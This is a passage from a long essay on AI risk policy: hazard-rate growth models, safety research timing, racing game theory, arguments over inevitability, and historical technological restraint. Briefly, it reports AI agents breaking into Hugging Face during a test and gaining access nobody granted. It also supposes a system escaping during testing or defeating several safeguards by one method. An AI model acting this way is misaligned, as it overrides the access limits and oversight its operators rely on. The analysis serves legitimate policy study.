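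Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model adds a government that chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄A^α x^β

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible output that people consume, and δ̄, α and β are constants. More advanced technology raises the hazard, and giving up consumption lowers it. They assume that β is greater than α, so a society that kept its consumption fixed and spent all further growth on safety would become safer.

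At first people are poor enough to value extra consumption more than safety, so the hazard rises. Once they are richer, they spend a growing share of output on safety, and the hazard falls. Economists call such a rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed one for income inequality. The hazard falls fast enough to give a chance of lasting survival only if γ is greater than 1.

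In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard today is about 0.1% a year and starts to fall about 25 years from now. With their chosen values, it eventually falls by about 0.4% a year, which leaves plenty of time for a catastrophe to happen. The chance of never having one is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, so acceleration helps only a little even in this favourable setting.

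There is some evidence that richer societies spend more on safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the rising share of spending that goes to health and the sharp increase in research on alternative energy. But this evidence concerns dangers that people can see, and patients who pay for treatment mostly protect themselves. Protection from extinction benefits everyone, so each country has a reason to let others pay for it.

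In a discussion of Aschenbrenner's original draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman made the related objection that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. The model omits this motive because it has a single planner and therefore no rivals. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a 2025 paper by Growiec and Prettner, likewise warns that a lack of coordination could prevent risk from falling.

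According to a summary of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the original model tied risk to consumption, although the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. The 2024 version ties the hazard directly to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers his objection. In the 2020 version, Aschenbrenner had warned that catastrophe might be impossible to avert if economic growth strongly raised the hazard and research brought rapidly diminishing returns.

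### The danger of moving too fast

Another objection is that the hazard may come mostly from inventing and testing new technologies. One commenter on the original draft suggested that if growth stopped for 1,000 years, the hazard would drop almost to zero because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner now distinguish this "transition risk" from "state risk", the danger from technology that already exists.

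If each experiment carries the same risk whenever it is done, doing them all sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, though never doing them would avoid it. Speed adds to the risk when rushing makes each experiment more dangerous. Suppose a ten-year programme carries a hazard of 1% a year, and doubling its speed quadruples the yearly hazard. The faster programme takes five years, but its cumulative hazard is 20% instead of 10%.

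A simple formula combines the two kinds of risk. Let v be the speed of progress, with today's speed equal to 1, and let s be the yearly hazard from existing technology. Suppose that new technology adds a yearly hazard of cv². The cumulative hazard over a fixed amount of progress is then proportional to

s/v + cv

This is lowest when v = √(s/c). The safest speed is twice today's if existing technology causes four times as much of today's hazard as new technology does, and half today's if the ratio is reversed. Stopping is safest only if existing technology poses no danger.

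In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes them as saying that the safest rate can be finite when faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous.

These results are about technology as a whole, so they don't show that faster AI development is safer. A country can speed up vaccines while slowing down AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that supporting protective technologies while discouraging dangerous ones may reduce risk more than changing the pace of all technology.

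### Buying time for AI safety research

In "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026), Nick Bostrom asks when to develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He considers only people alive today and compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because they will otherwise die of old age or disease. Under many assumptions, he recommends building the system quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment.

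About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, delaying it by a year would save lives on balance only if the delay reduced the chance of superintelligence killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A year of safety research could easily do that at first, but each further year would probably reduce the risk by less. Anyone who also counts future generations would wait much longer, since extinction would prevent those people from ever living.

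How much a delay helps depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models and research on safety. In the model, a regulator wants to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling without delaying any stage of development by more than a year, because a rival might catch up during a longer delay.

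Gan's example uses guesses by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Without new safety research, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving would take just under three months, and the whole reduction about 17 months. The regulator allows 30 months, which is the 18 that development would take at full speed plus the extra year. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could meet both limits.

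One workable policy is to do safety research first and develop more capable models later. The delay is a smaller sacrifice than it seems because computing power keeps growing. In the example, it quadruples each year, so a company that starts a year late can follow its original development path with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research.

The most cautious version of this policy satisfies both promises even if research is only a little more productive than the minimum. It leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose all the value they would have received in the first two years, and 13% of what they would have received over five. If research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's figures imply, the version with the smallest loss to customers needs only seven and a half months of safety research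 at the start, and customers lose 4.1% of the value over five years.

All of these figures are as uncertain as the original guesses. But they show why a short delay could matter a great deal when hazards are high, even though a ten-year change made almost no difference in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a related 2026 paper, adds that slower research lengthens exposure to existing models but does not add to the risk from creating new ones. Whether slowing down helps therefore depends on the size of each hazard and how much the extra time improves safety.

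### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such calculations rest on a mistaken view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they describe AI as a powerful tool comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect people to stay in control of it without drastic restrictions.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products from them, and adopting those products. Methods can improve quickly, but organisations need years to change how they work. Factories took almost 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign them around it. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases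 in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of AI's risks come from its use, so slow adoption leaves time to make it safe. In the earlier formula, they expect g to be low where mistakes are most dangerous.

They also expect safety to improve for commercial reasons. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise and Uber, whose safety problems helped end their programmes. Early aviation companies competed to cut safety costs until regulators made them pay for their failures. Social media is their counterexample, because researchers still can't agree how much harm it causes, and neither customers nor regulators have forced companies to change much. Market pressure is therefore likely to work better when AI causes obvious harm, such as a car crash, than when it slowly weakens public trust.

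For dangers that remain, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They divide the measures into four groups:

- protecting democracy, the press and fair labour markets against shocks of any kind
- building technical knowledge in government, funding research on risks and requiring developers to be open about dangerous systems
- setting up early warnings, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and defences against known threats
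- encouraging competition, open models and several regulators instead of one

They believe the first three groups would help no matter what AI turns out to be. They admit that the fourth could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they advise governments to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course.

They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which means limiting powerful AI to a few organisations. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and cheaper training would make such limits ever harder to enforce without intrusive surveillance. The limits would also leave more applications sharing the same few models and their flaws. They prefer to strengthen whatever an attacker would target. Email filters, for example, stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

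Their argument leaves out military AI, where rivalry is strongest, and relies on AI never becoming much more capable than people who use AI themselves. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because further research could show that the true risk is zero. But research could also show that the risk is high, so this uncertainty is a reason to investigate rather than assume safety. In a later presentation, Narayanan summarised preparation for catastrophic risks as "work to do but we're on track".

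*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this doesn't make it an ordinary technology. They also expect a system to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone gives it access to important ones. The events of July 2026 cast doubt on that safeguard, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test and got access nobody had given them. The incident fits another part of the essay better, since tighter limits on what each agent could reach might have contained it.

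Resilience can work only if something is left to recover. A society that reacts well to cyberattacks and failing banks will be much safer from most of the dangers described so far. Reacting well protects it less against a permanent catastrophe, unless its defences stop the catastrophe in its early stages.

### Does safety have to be perfect forever?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, believes that nobody can manage superintelligence. In a September 2026 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, he compared lasting control of it to a perpetual motion machine. A "perpetual safety machine" would have to work without a single mistake, no matter how capable the system became, who interacted with it or what it learned. He doesn't think any complex software can do that.

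People have never made human beings perfectly safe either, he says, but no person is much more powerful than everyone else combined, as a superintelligent system would be. He also thinks testing offers little protection, because the system might already be able to escape while people test it. He favours a permanent ban on general superintelligence and supports narrow AI tools for particular problems.

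According to Yampolskiy, some colleagues reply that everyone already knows no software is completely safe. Others expect AI to help make later AI safe. He dismisses the second reply because nobody has shown a method that would work for superintelligence. That fairly describes current research, but it doesn't prove such a method is impossible.

The arithmetic supports only part of Yampolskiy's argument. If the yearly chance of a fatal mistake stays above some fixed level, however low, a catastrophe is certain eventually. But people could survive without the chance ever reaching zero, if it fell fast enough. If it started at 1% a year and halved every decade, as the risk of flying has, the chance of never making a fatal mistake would be about 87%. Yampolskiy therefore needs to show that the risk has a floor, or that it will rise as systems become more capable.

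His claim that one mistake is enough also assumes that nothing else would stop the harm. If three independent safeguards each fail once in 100 times, all three fail together once in a million times. Engineers layer safeguards this way in aircraft and nuclear plants. But an AI system looking for ways around the safeguards might defeat all three by the same method, so the true figure could be much closer to one in 100.

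A permanent ban faces the same difficulty. If the chance of someone breaking it were 1% a year, the chance of a breach within a century would be 63%. Yampolskiy says "not doing things is very easy", but he also thinks every leading developer would have to stop at the same time, under pressure from the United States and China. A breach might be less dangerous than a failure of control, because other countries could discover it before anyone had finished building the system. A ban that eventually failed would still have given researchers more years to work on safety.

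## Why the growth is said to be unstoppable

Yampolskiy's ban would require every leading developer to stop at the same time. People who call AI unstoppable doubt that this can happen, for four main reasons. Rivals will race, if one inventor gives up an invention someone else will make it, societies come to depend on what they have adopted, and technology as a whole may follow a course that nobody controls. These mechanisms differ, so evidence for one may not support the others.

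### Competition

Suppose two companies are trying to build the same powerful AI system, and each can either work carefully or race. Finishing first without causing a catastrophe is worth 100 points, and any other outcome is worth nothing. A careful winner has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a winner that raced has a 40% chance. If both companies choose the same approach, each is equally likely to win. If only one races, it has a 90% chance of winning.

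When both are careful, each can expect 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45 points. The same method gives a company's other results:

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 45 | 9 |
| Company races | 54 | 30 |

Each company expects more points from racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and expect 30 points each, although they would expect 45 each if both were careful. Neither can reach that outcome alone, because a company that turns careful while its rival races drops from 30 points to 9, and the chance of a catastrophe falls only from 40% to 37%.

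The trap depends on the numbers, though. If racing carried a 60% chance of catastrophe, a company that raced against a careful rival could expect only 36 points, so it would do better to be careful too. It would still race if it expected its rival to race, but the problem would then be one of trust, which is easier to solve than temptation. The same thing happens if the chance of catastrophe stays at 40% but each company values its rival's success at 50 points instead of zero. So whether developers face this trap depends partly on how dangerous they think racing is and how much they mind losing.

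*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with more teams. Each team has an ability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where teams don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster (as in the table above). The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own precautions.

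If nobody knows how able any team is, including their own, each of n teams chooses

s = µ/(en)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Every extra team beyond that point lowers s. With µ = 4, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as it would from a quarter of the whole range of ability. The formulas for that case, with enmity at 1, give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
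|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own ability | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's ability | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because the leader can see how close the next team is. With full information and enmity at 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 sets its precautions at 0.3, leaving a 70% chance of disaster. Adding teams usually narrows the gap between the top two.

This gives the argument from interaction density some support, since news of rivals' progress is a kind of interaction and raises the risk. But adding teams doesn't always raise the risk. If enmity falls to 0.5 and teams know only their own ability, the risk is about 4% with five teams and 5% with two, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats four others. With full information, the same fall in enmity cuts the risk with five teams from 45% to 27%.

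Armstrong and colleagues thought that agreements might move teams away from the equilibrium altogether, and they did not conclude that the race is unavoidable. They also suggested merging teams, sharing discoveries and building trust. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on their model to study a promise by AI companies to share exceptional profits. Such a promise could work much like lower enmity, because the losers would gain from the winner's success.

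In 2013 Armstrong and his co-authors thought developers effectively didn't know their own ability, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Developers have since learned much more about where they stand from public rankings of AI systems. Secrecy could limit this knowledge, but Armstrong and his co-authors warned that it also makes agreements harder to reach. An inspector, which the model does not include, might avoid some of this difficulty by reporting what precautions a company takes but not how capable its AI systems are.

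*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds a problem that can arise even among groups that aren't hostile to each other. When several groups can each take a dangerous step alone, the least cautious one decides for everybody. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. If 72 groups each had a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be over 97%. With five groups, it would be 23%. The risk depends on how many groups could actually build the system, and a project can study general intelligence without being able to afford a frontier model.

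Competition can also drive growth without anyone choosing to race. In Clearer Thinking's *Darwinian Demons* (2025), a podcast interview, the entrepreneur Kristian Rönn describes selection pressures that favour behaviour harmful to others. Suppose nine of ten equally large companies limit their growth to 10% a year for safety, while the tenth grows by 30%. The tenth company's market share rises from 10% to 37% in ten years and 76% in twenty, even if no company changes its policy. Rönn also describes selection that favours cooperation, and governments can influence which kind prevails. He credits early German subsidies with helping to make solar power cheaper than fossil fuels in most places, so that companies could pollute less without losing money.

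### Races with many rounds

AI companies release one model after another, so they can respond to each other's choices. Suppose the points in the first table are what a company earns from one generation of models, and each company stays careful until it sees the other race, then races in every later generation. A company that races first earns 54 points instead of 45 in that generation, a gain of 9, but earns 15 fewer points in each later one. Racing first therefore benefits the company only if the chance of another generation is below 37.5%.

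Whether cheating pays depends heavily on how quickly the rival notices it. If the rival needs two generations to notice, cheating pays whenever the chance of another generation is below about 61%. Penalties can help when companies are impatient. If inspectors catch half of the companies that race, a fine of more than 18 points makes racing against a careful rival unprofitable. Keeping a company careful when its rival races would take a fine of more than 42 points.

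Researchers have built similar penalties into models of AI development. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe work costs more and is slower, but each time a company neglects safety, its risk of a setback rises. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that the public finds out about the neglect and refuses to use the product. Companies in this model share the market in proportion to their speed, so one that works 1.5 times as fast by neglecting safety gets 60% of the market against a safe rival, instead of 50%. If the chance of exposure is above one in six, the company loses more than it gains.

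Those penalties fall on the company that cut corners. An existential catastrophe would also harm its careful rivals, so their own caution would protect them less.

People don't always play such games the way the equations predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired volunteers as rival companies that chose safe or unsafe development over at least five rounds (ten on average). Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. An agreement between equals may therefore become harder to keep as soon as one of them pulls ahead.

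Repeated play makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because it is also an equilibrium for both companies to always race. Repetition stops helping if one round decides everything, because a company that expects its next model to give it a permanent lead has no reason to fear what its rival will do afterward. Agreements are therefore more likely to hold if the companies make them while the decisive round still seems far away.

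### Simultaneous invention

A race between two companies ends if both agree to stop. The history of invention suggests that a third might then take their place.

In *Are Inventions Inevitable*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) drew on a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and that it does not depend on any single inventor. For example, at least six men claimed to have been the first to apply electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was bound to follow once railways and electric motors existed.

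In *Convergence* (2010), the writer Kevin Kelly gathers more recent evidence. In a 1974 survey of 1,718 American scientists, 46% believed that others had anticipated their work once or twice, and another 16% said at least three times. A study of patent disputes over near-simultaneous inventions found that in 70% of cases the two sides had working models within a year of each other.

This is good evidence that losing one inventor rarely matters, but much weaker evidence that an invention would still appear if most of the people working on it stopped. Suppose enough teams are working on a problem that, on average, five would solve it independently. If their successes are random, the chance that none of them succeeds is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. Removing a fifth of the teams raises that to only 1.8%, but removing nine-tenths raises it to 61%. So a company may be right that someone else will build a technology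 if it doesn't, but a restriction that binds nearly everyone could still prevent it from being built.

Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out everything that nobody invented. Kelly reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton studied 1,546 cases and found that the numbers with two, three or more discoverers followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare, independent events produce. Kelly takes this to mean that inventors are largely interchangeable. But a Poisson distribution also includes cases with no discoverer. If possible inventions averaged one discoverer each in some period, 26% would have two or more and 37% would have none. That 37% might be invented later or not at all.

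Some societies leave a known invention unused. Luke Drago points out in *Technocalvinism* that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but not on carts. He also notes that the Greeks built a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and that nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. These cases are evidence against the idea that invention and use follow automatically once the parts exist, but they don't show that a society can choose to do without something all its rivals are using.

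The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become almost inevitable when enough knowledge and tools have accumulated and many investigators turn their attention to the problem. This account leaves more room for control. A government can't easily remove knowledge that people already have, but it can influence how many of them get money and equipment to work on a problem.

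Kelly's own account of the atomic bomb illustrates the difference. During the Second World War, six teams in four countries independently found a formula for when a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. Four treated it as mere theory. Two used it in their experiments, and only one of those built a bomb. The formula was probably bound to appear at about that time, but the bomb also required a vast industrial programme. A frontier model is more like the bomb than the formula, because a company needs far more than the idea to train one.

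### Entrenchment

A technology can also become hard to stop as people and industries come to depend on it. The American historian Thomas Hughes called this technological momentum. People can shape or reject a young technology more easily than a mature one, which has factories built for it and specialists, investors and customers with reasons to keep it going. The car, for example, reshaped American cities until many residents could hardly manage without one.

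Hughes developed the idea in a 1969 study of the German chemical industry. BASF had mastered high-pressure chemistry to make ammonia, then looked for other uses for its plant and expertise. It moved on to methanol and, as part of the larger firm IG Farben, to petrol made from coal. By 1933 IG Farben had invested so heavily in synthetic petrol that it sought help from the new Nazi government. A large organisation with valuable skills had strong reasons to continue, though nothing in the chemistry required it to.

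In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that governments can change a technology cheaply early on, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people depend on it and change has become expensive. If giving up a technology costs $1 billion in its first year and the cost doubles every year, it costs $512 billion in the tenth. A government that waits until then for clear evidence may be unable to afford to act on it.

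The Collingridge dilemma is a serious obstacle to stopping AI, but it supports acting early and doesn't prove that action is impossible. It also applies more to existing models than to future ones. Hospitals, banks and software companies may come to rely on today's models, so withdrawing them would cause disruption. Nobody relies on models that haven't been trained yet, so a limit on new frontier training would leave existing services running. It would still hurt the companies, suppliers and investors who have staked large sums on continued growth, and who are a source of momentum in Hughes's sense.

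Collingridge's remedy was closer to managing than to stopping. He recommended small steps, flexible designs and decisions spread among many people, so that mistakes would be easy to discover and correct. This approach, like aviation's method of learning from crashes, suits AI's ordinary failures far better than a catastrophe nobody survives.

### Technology as a whole

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made a much broader claim in *The Technological Society* (1954). By "technique" he meant the search for the most efficient method in every field, including bureaucracy and advertising as well as machines. He believed that once one method is measurably more efficient than the rest, people adopt it with hardly any real choice. Each technique also creates problems that call for further techniques. Ellul concluded that technical progress is irreversible within a civilisation and tends to grow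 geometrically, which makes him one of the closest forerunners of the argument from interaction density.

Ellul nevertheless denied being a fatalist. In his foreword to the American edition, he accepted that events could go differently if enough people recognised what was happening and asserted their freedom. Calling something "efficient" also assumes a purpose without stating it. A motorway may be the most efficient way to move cars but a poor way to give children somewhere safe to play.

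Kelly makes a more limited claim of inevitability: the general form of an invention is bound to appear in roughly its own era, but its details depend on people, money and luck. At least 23 inventors made incandescent light bulbs before Edison, with different filaments, wires and bases. On this view, the electric light was inevitable, though Edison's version of it wasn't. For AI, the details Kelly leaves open could include most of what matters for safety, such as who controls a system and what its developers train it to do.

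In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kelly offers three kinds of evidence: trends that hold steady despite attempts to shift them, similar sequences of invention on separate continents, and simultaneous discovery. He admits that indisputable proof would require a time machine, to rerun history and see whether the same inventions return.

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) stated a more exact version, the technological completion conjecture: if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

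The conjecture gives good reason to doubt that a permanent ban on AI alone would hold. Even if nobody funds a particular line of research, general progress in instruments and understanding may make it so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. But Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. Some possible technology might be too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or some capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though other research continues. A lasting ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second case, so using the conjecture to show that such a ban is impossible assumes the conclusion.

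The conjecture also gives no date, and Bostrom says that having a capability doesn't mean that anyone will use it. He adds that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and institutions in place when they do. Someone who accepts the whole conjecture can therefore still support decades of delay, since safety researchers could use that time to make a dangerous system less likely to cause a catastrophe.

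### "Already written"

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, argue that physical constraints and economic incentives make societies develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where obstacles can delay its arrival but not prevent it. They also argue that AI that fully replaces human workers will outcompete AI that only assists them.

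Its evidence includes simultaneous inventions and the similarities between Aztec and Spanish societies, which had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigation, monumental buildings, money and tax officials. Barnett and his co-authors accept that governments have restricted some technologies, but they think this works only where substitutes exist, as coal and gas do for nuclear power. They expect control to fail when a technology brings a quick and overwhelming advantage, as nuclear weapons did. They treat human cloning as a possible exception, but say its benefits would take decades or longer to appear and it has been feasible for only about a generation.

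Drago objects that the claim can no longer be refuted. If people develop a technology, that counts as evidence that it was inevitable, and if they don't, the explanation is that its advantage was too small or that not enough time has passed. The claim would be easier to test if the essay named a date by which cloning, or another restricted technology, should have become common.

Drago also argues that people can change the order in which technologies arrive. Governments and investors supported renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. AI, too, received early support that ordinary profit-seeking would not have provided, including the donations that founded OpenAI as a non-profit. He thinks the field is unusually open to influence because it has so few leading researchers, which makes each one's choice of what to work on matter more. But this scarcity allows a few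 people to speed up a dangerous project.

Drago also objects, less convincingly, that people who truly believed an outcome was inevitable would not need to work for it. But Kelly observes that inventors hurry because they expect someone else to get there first, so a company can believe that automation is certain and still want to own it.

The essay's own concessions are a stronger objection to the fourth claim. Barnett and colleagues grant that people may be able to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use, and say only that people seem unable to forgo it entirely. If delay is possible, societies have more choices than hastening automation or waiting for others to do it. Barnett and colleagues reject delay because they expect full automation to bring enormous wealth and medical progress. That is a judgement about what people should want, and it would need the same defence whether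 or not automation were inevitable. They also have a commercial interest in automation, since the essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers.

One of their examples even suggests a method of control. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. If models appear so soon after the computing power they need becomes available, limiting that power should delay them.

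### Trends and laws

Much of the case for inevitability extends a past trend into the future. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that this confuses trends with laws. A law of nature holds wherever its conditions are met, whereas a trend describes a particular period and lasts only as long as the circumstances that sustain it. Popper's example was population growth, which could persist for centuries and then change within a decade.

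*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, makes a similar point about forecasts of AI. Hanson used past eras of economic growth to estimate how fast AI might transform the economy. The reply questions what justifies this method. In its example, a forecaster judging whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction would study the bomb's physical and economic effects, not the usual length of economic transitions. Hanson answered in the comments that his critic offered no other basis for estimating the rate of change, only uncertainty.

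He has a point, because a long trend is often the best available guide to what happens next. But past growth, however consistent, supports only the forecast that growth will probably continue if nobody intervenes. It would be evidence that nobody can intervene only if people had tried to stop the growth and failed. Hardly anyone has tried to stop the growth of interactions as a whole, so we can learn little from its long rise about what a determined attempt would achieve.

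### From the whole to one part

Even if nobody can halt the growth of interactions, someone might still be able to halt the training of frontier models, just as a mayor who can't stop a city's traffic can still close a street. Concluding that the training can't be stopped because the overall growth can't be stopped is what logicians call the fallacy of division, which means assuming that whatever is true of a whole is true of each part.

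Suppose AI accounted for 5 of every 100 interactions and all interactions grew by 20% a year. If AI disappeared, growth in the rest would bring the total back to 100 in less than four months, and the drop might barely show on a long-run curve. Nokia's forecast for 2035 implies that interactions could still grow without AI even if its share were much larger.

The inference holds only if whatever makes the overall growth unstoppable also applies to frontier training. Communication is hard to stop mainly because billions of people own a device that can send a message, and no government could watch them all. A ban on frontier training would face the same difficulty if training took only such a device and a method anyone could download. But at present it also takes a huge quantity of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make.

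The inference could also hold if blocked development moved elsewhere. A cap on the size of models would achieve little if thousands of small models working together could do everything a large one can, or if better methods soon produced the same abilities with much less computing power. Enforcement might also fail if inspectors could not tell dangerous training from ordinary computing and so could stop it only by shutting down both.

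A defender of the argument could also reply that even if only a handful of governments and companies can train frontier models, none of them will stop because each fears the others. That may be true, and past attempts at restraint are the best place to look for evidence. But it would be just as true if interactions had stopped growing years ago, so anyone who relies on this reply has replaced the argument from interaction density with a shorter one, that AI is dangerous and its developers won't stop.

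A halt to frontier training would directly address the danger if the main threat is a single system much more capable than today's, even as messages, trades and flights kept multiplying. It would do much less if the threat is large groups of agents acting together, because companies could keep copying the models they already have. Addressing that threat would require limits on how many agents run and what they can access.

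The answer may also change over time. If the cost of training a model with given abilities halves every year, a run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $1 million in ten years. A limit that now has to cover a few large companies might then have to cover thousands of laboratories. AI's inputs would be more like those of communication, which would make the inference from the whole to the part much harder to reject.

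## Technologies that were held back

History contains a fair number of examples of technological restraint, which is evidence against the claim that nobody gives up a technology that rivals might still build. The examples differ in what people gave up and for how long. In a delay, work stops and later resumes. In a lasting prohibition, work is meant to stop permanently. In a diversion, people switch to a safer substitute that gives them most of what they wanted. Delays show that people can slow a technology down, but only prohibitions and diversions can support the claim that AI can be stopped for good.

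### How researchers chose their cases

Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, compiled one of the best-known lists of technologies that were held back in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She argues that the world "barely pursues any technologies" and that slowing one down is quite ordinary. Her examples of valuable technologies that caution or ethics held back include nuclear power, fracking, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). She also cites vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

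Grace also doubts that profit drives invention as strongly as people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. The delay came from neglect, so it shows that a great benefit may not be enough to get a technology built quickly, but it doesn't show that people can hold one back on purpose.

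AI Impacts applies a stricter test. To qualify for AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, somebody must have stood to gain substantially from a technology and held back because of harm that would fall on others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied three cases, which AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes:

- Geoengineering might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments.
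- Italy banned nuclear power, and safety rules in the United States raised the cost of building plants tenfold.
- Companies could have tested COVID-19 vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers, which might have made the vaccines available more than a month earlier. The first such trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

One reason is that regulators take the blame when something they approved goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well. Restraint can also reinforce itself. After about 1970, builders of nuclear plants had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, so the plants remained expensive and fewer customers wanted them. But restraint that depends on a shared attitude can collapse. For years climate scientists hardly discussed geoengineering, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of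 papers on the subject rose more than 20-fold.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives more varied examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which the physicist Edward Teller proposed but nobody built. By his count, countries started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

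None of these collections can show how often restraint works. AI Impacts found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing, then chose promising ones to study. A list of 40 technologies that people held back could come from 50 attempts or 4,000.

Maas thinks memory also distorts the record in the opposite direction. People remember terrible new weapons and failed treaties better than weapons that nobody built. They may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how many cases are missing.

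The causes are uncertain too. Maas attributes the electric car's early twentieth-century decline to drivers who found petrol cars more masculine and better suited to touring, but the limited range of batteries surely mattered as well. He acknowledges that many projects ended because of cost, political infighting or doubts about feasibility, and that people held back because of risk, treaty commitments or public pressure in only a few cases. He also rates how strong the restraint was in each case and how well it would transfer to advanced AI, but calls these ratings subjective.

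AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists ozone-destroying chemicals and biological weapons only as plausible cases that the organization has not investigated. Both have long, well-documented histories, as does an earlier pause in genetic engineering.

### Recombinant DNA: a delay

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed that bacteria would copy it. Other biologists worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people.

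In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Other genetic research continued.

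No law backed this request, but researchers seem to have complied. The field was small, and the people asking for the pause were giving up their own experiments. Anyone who ignored the pause would also have had trouble benefiting, since scientists get credit by publishing their results.

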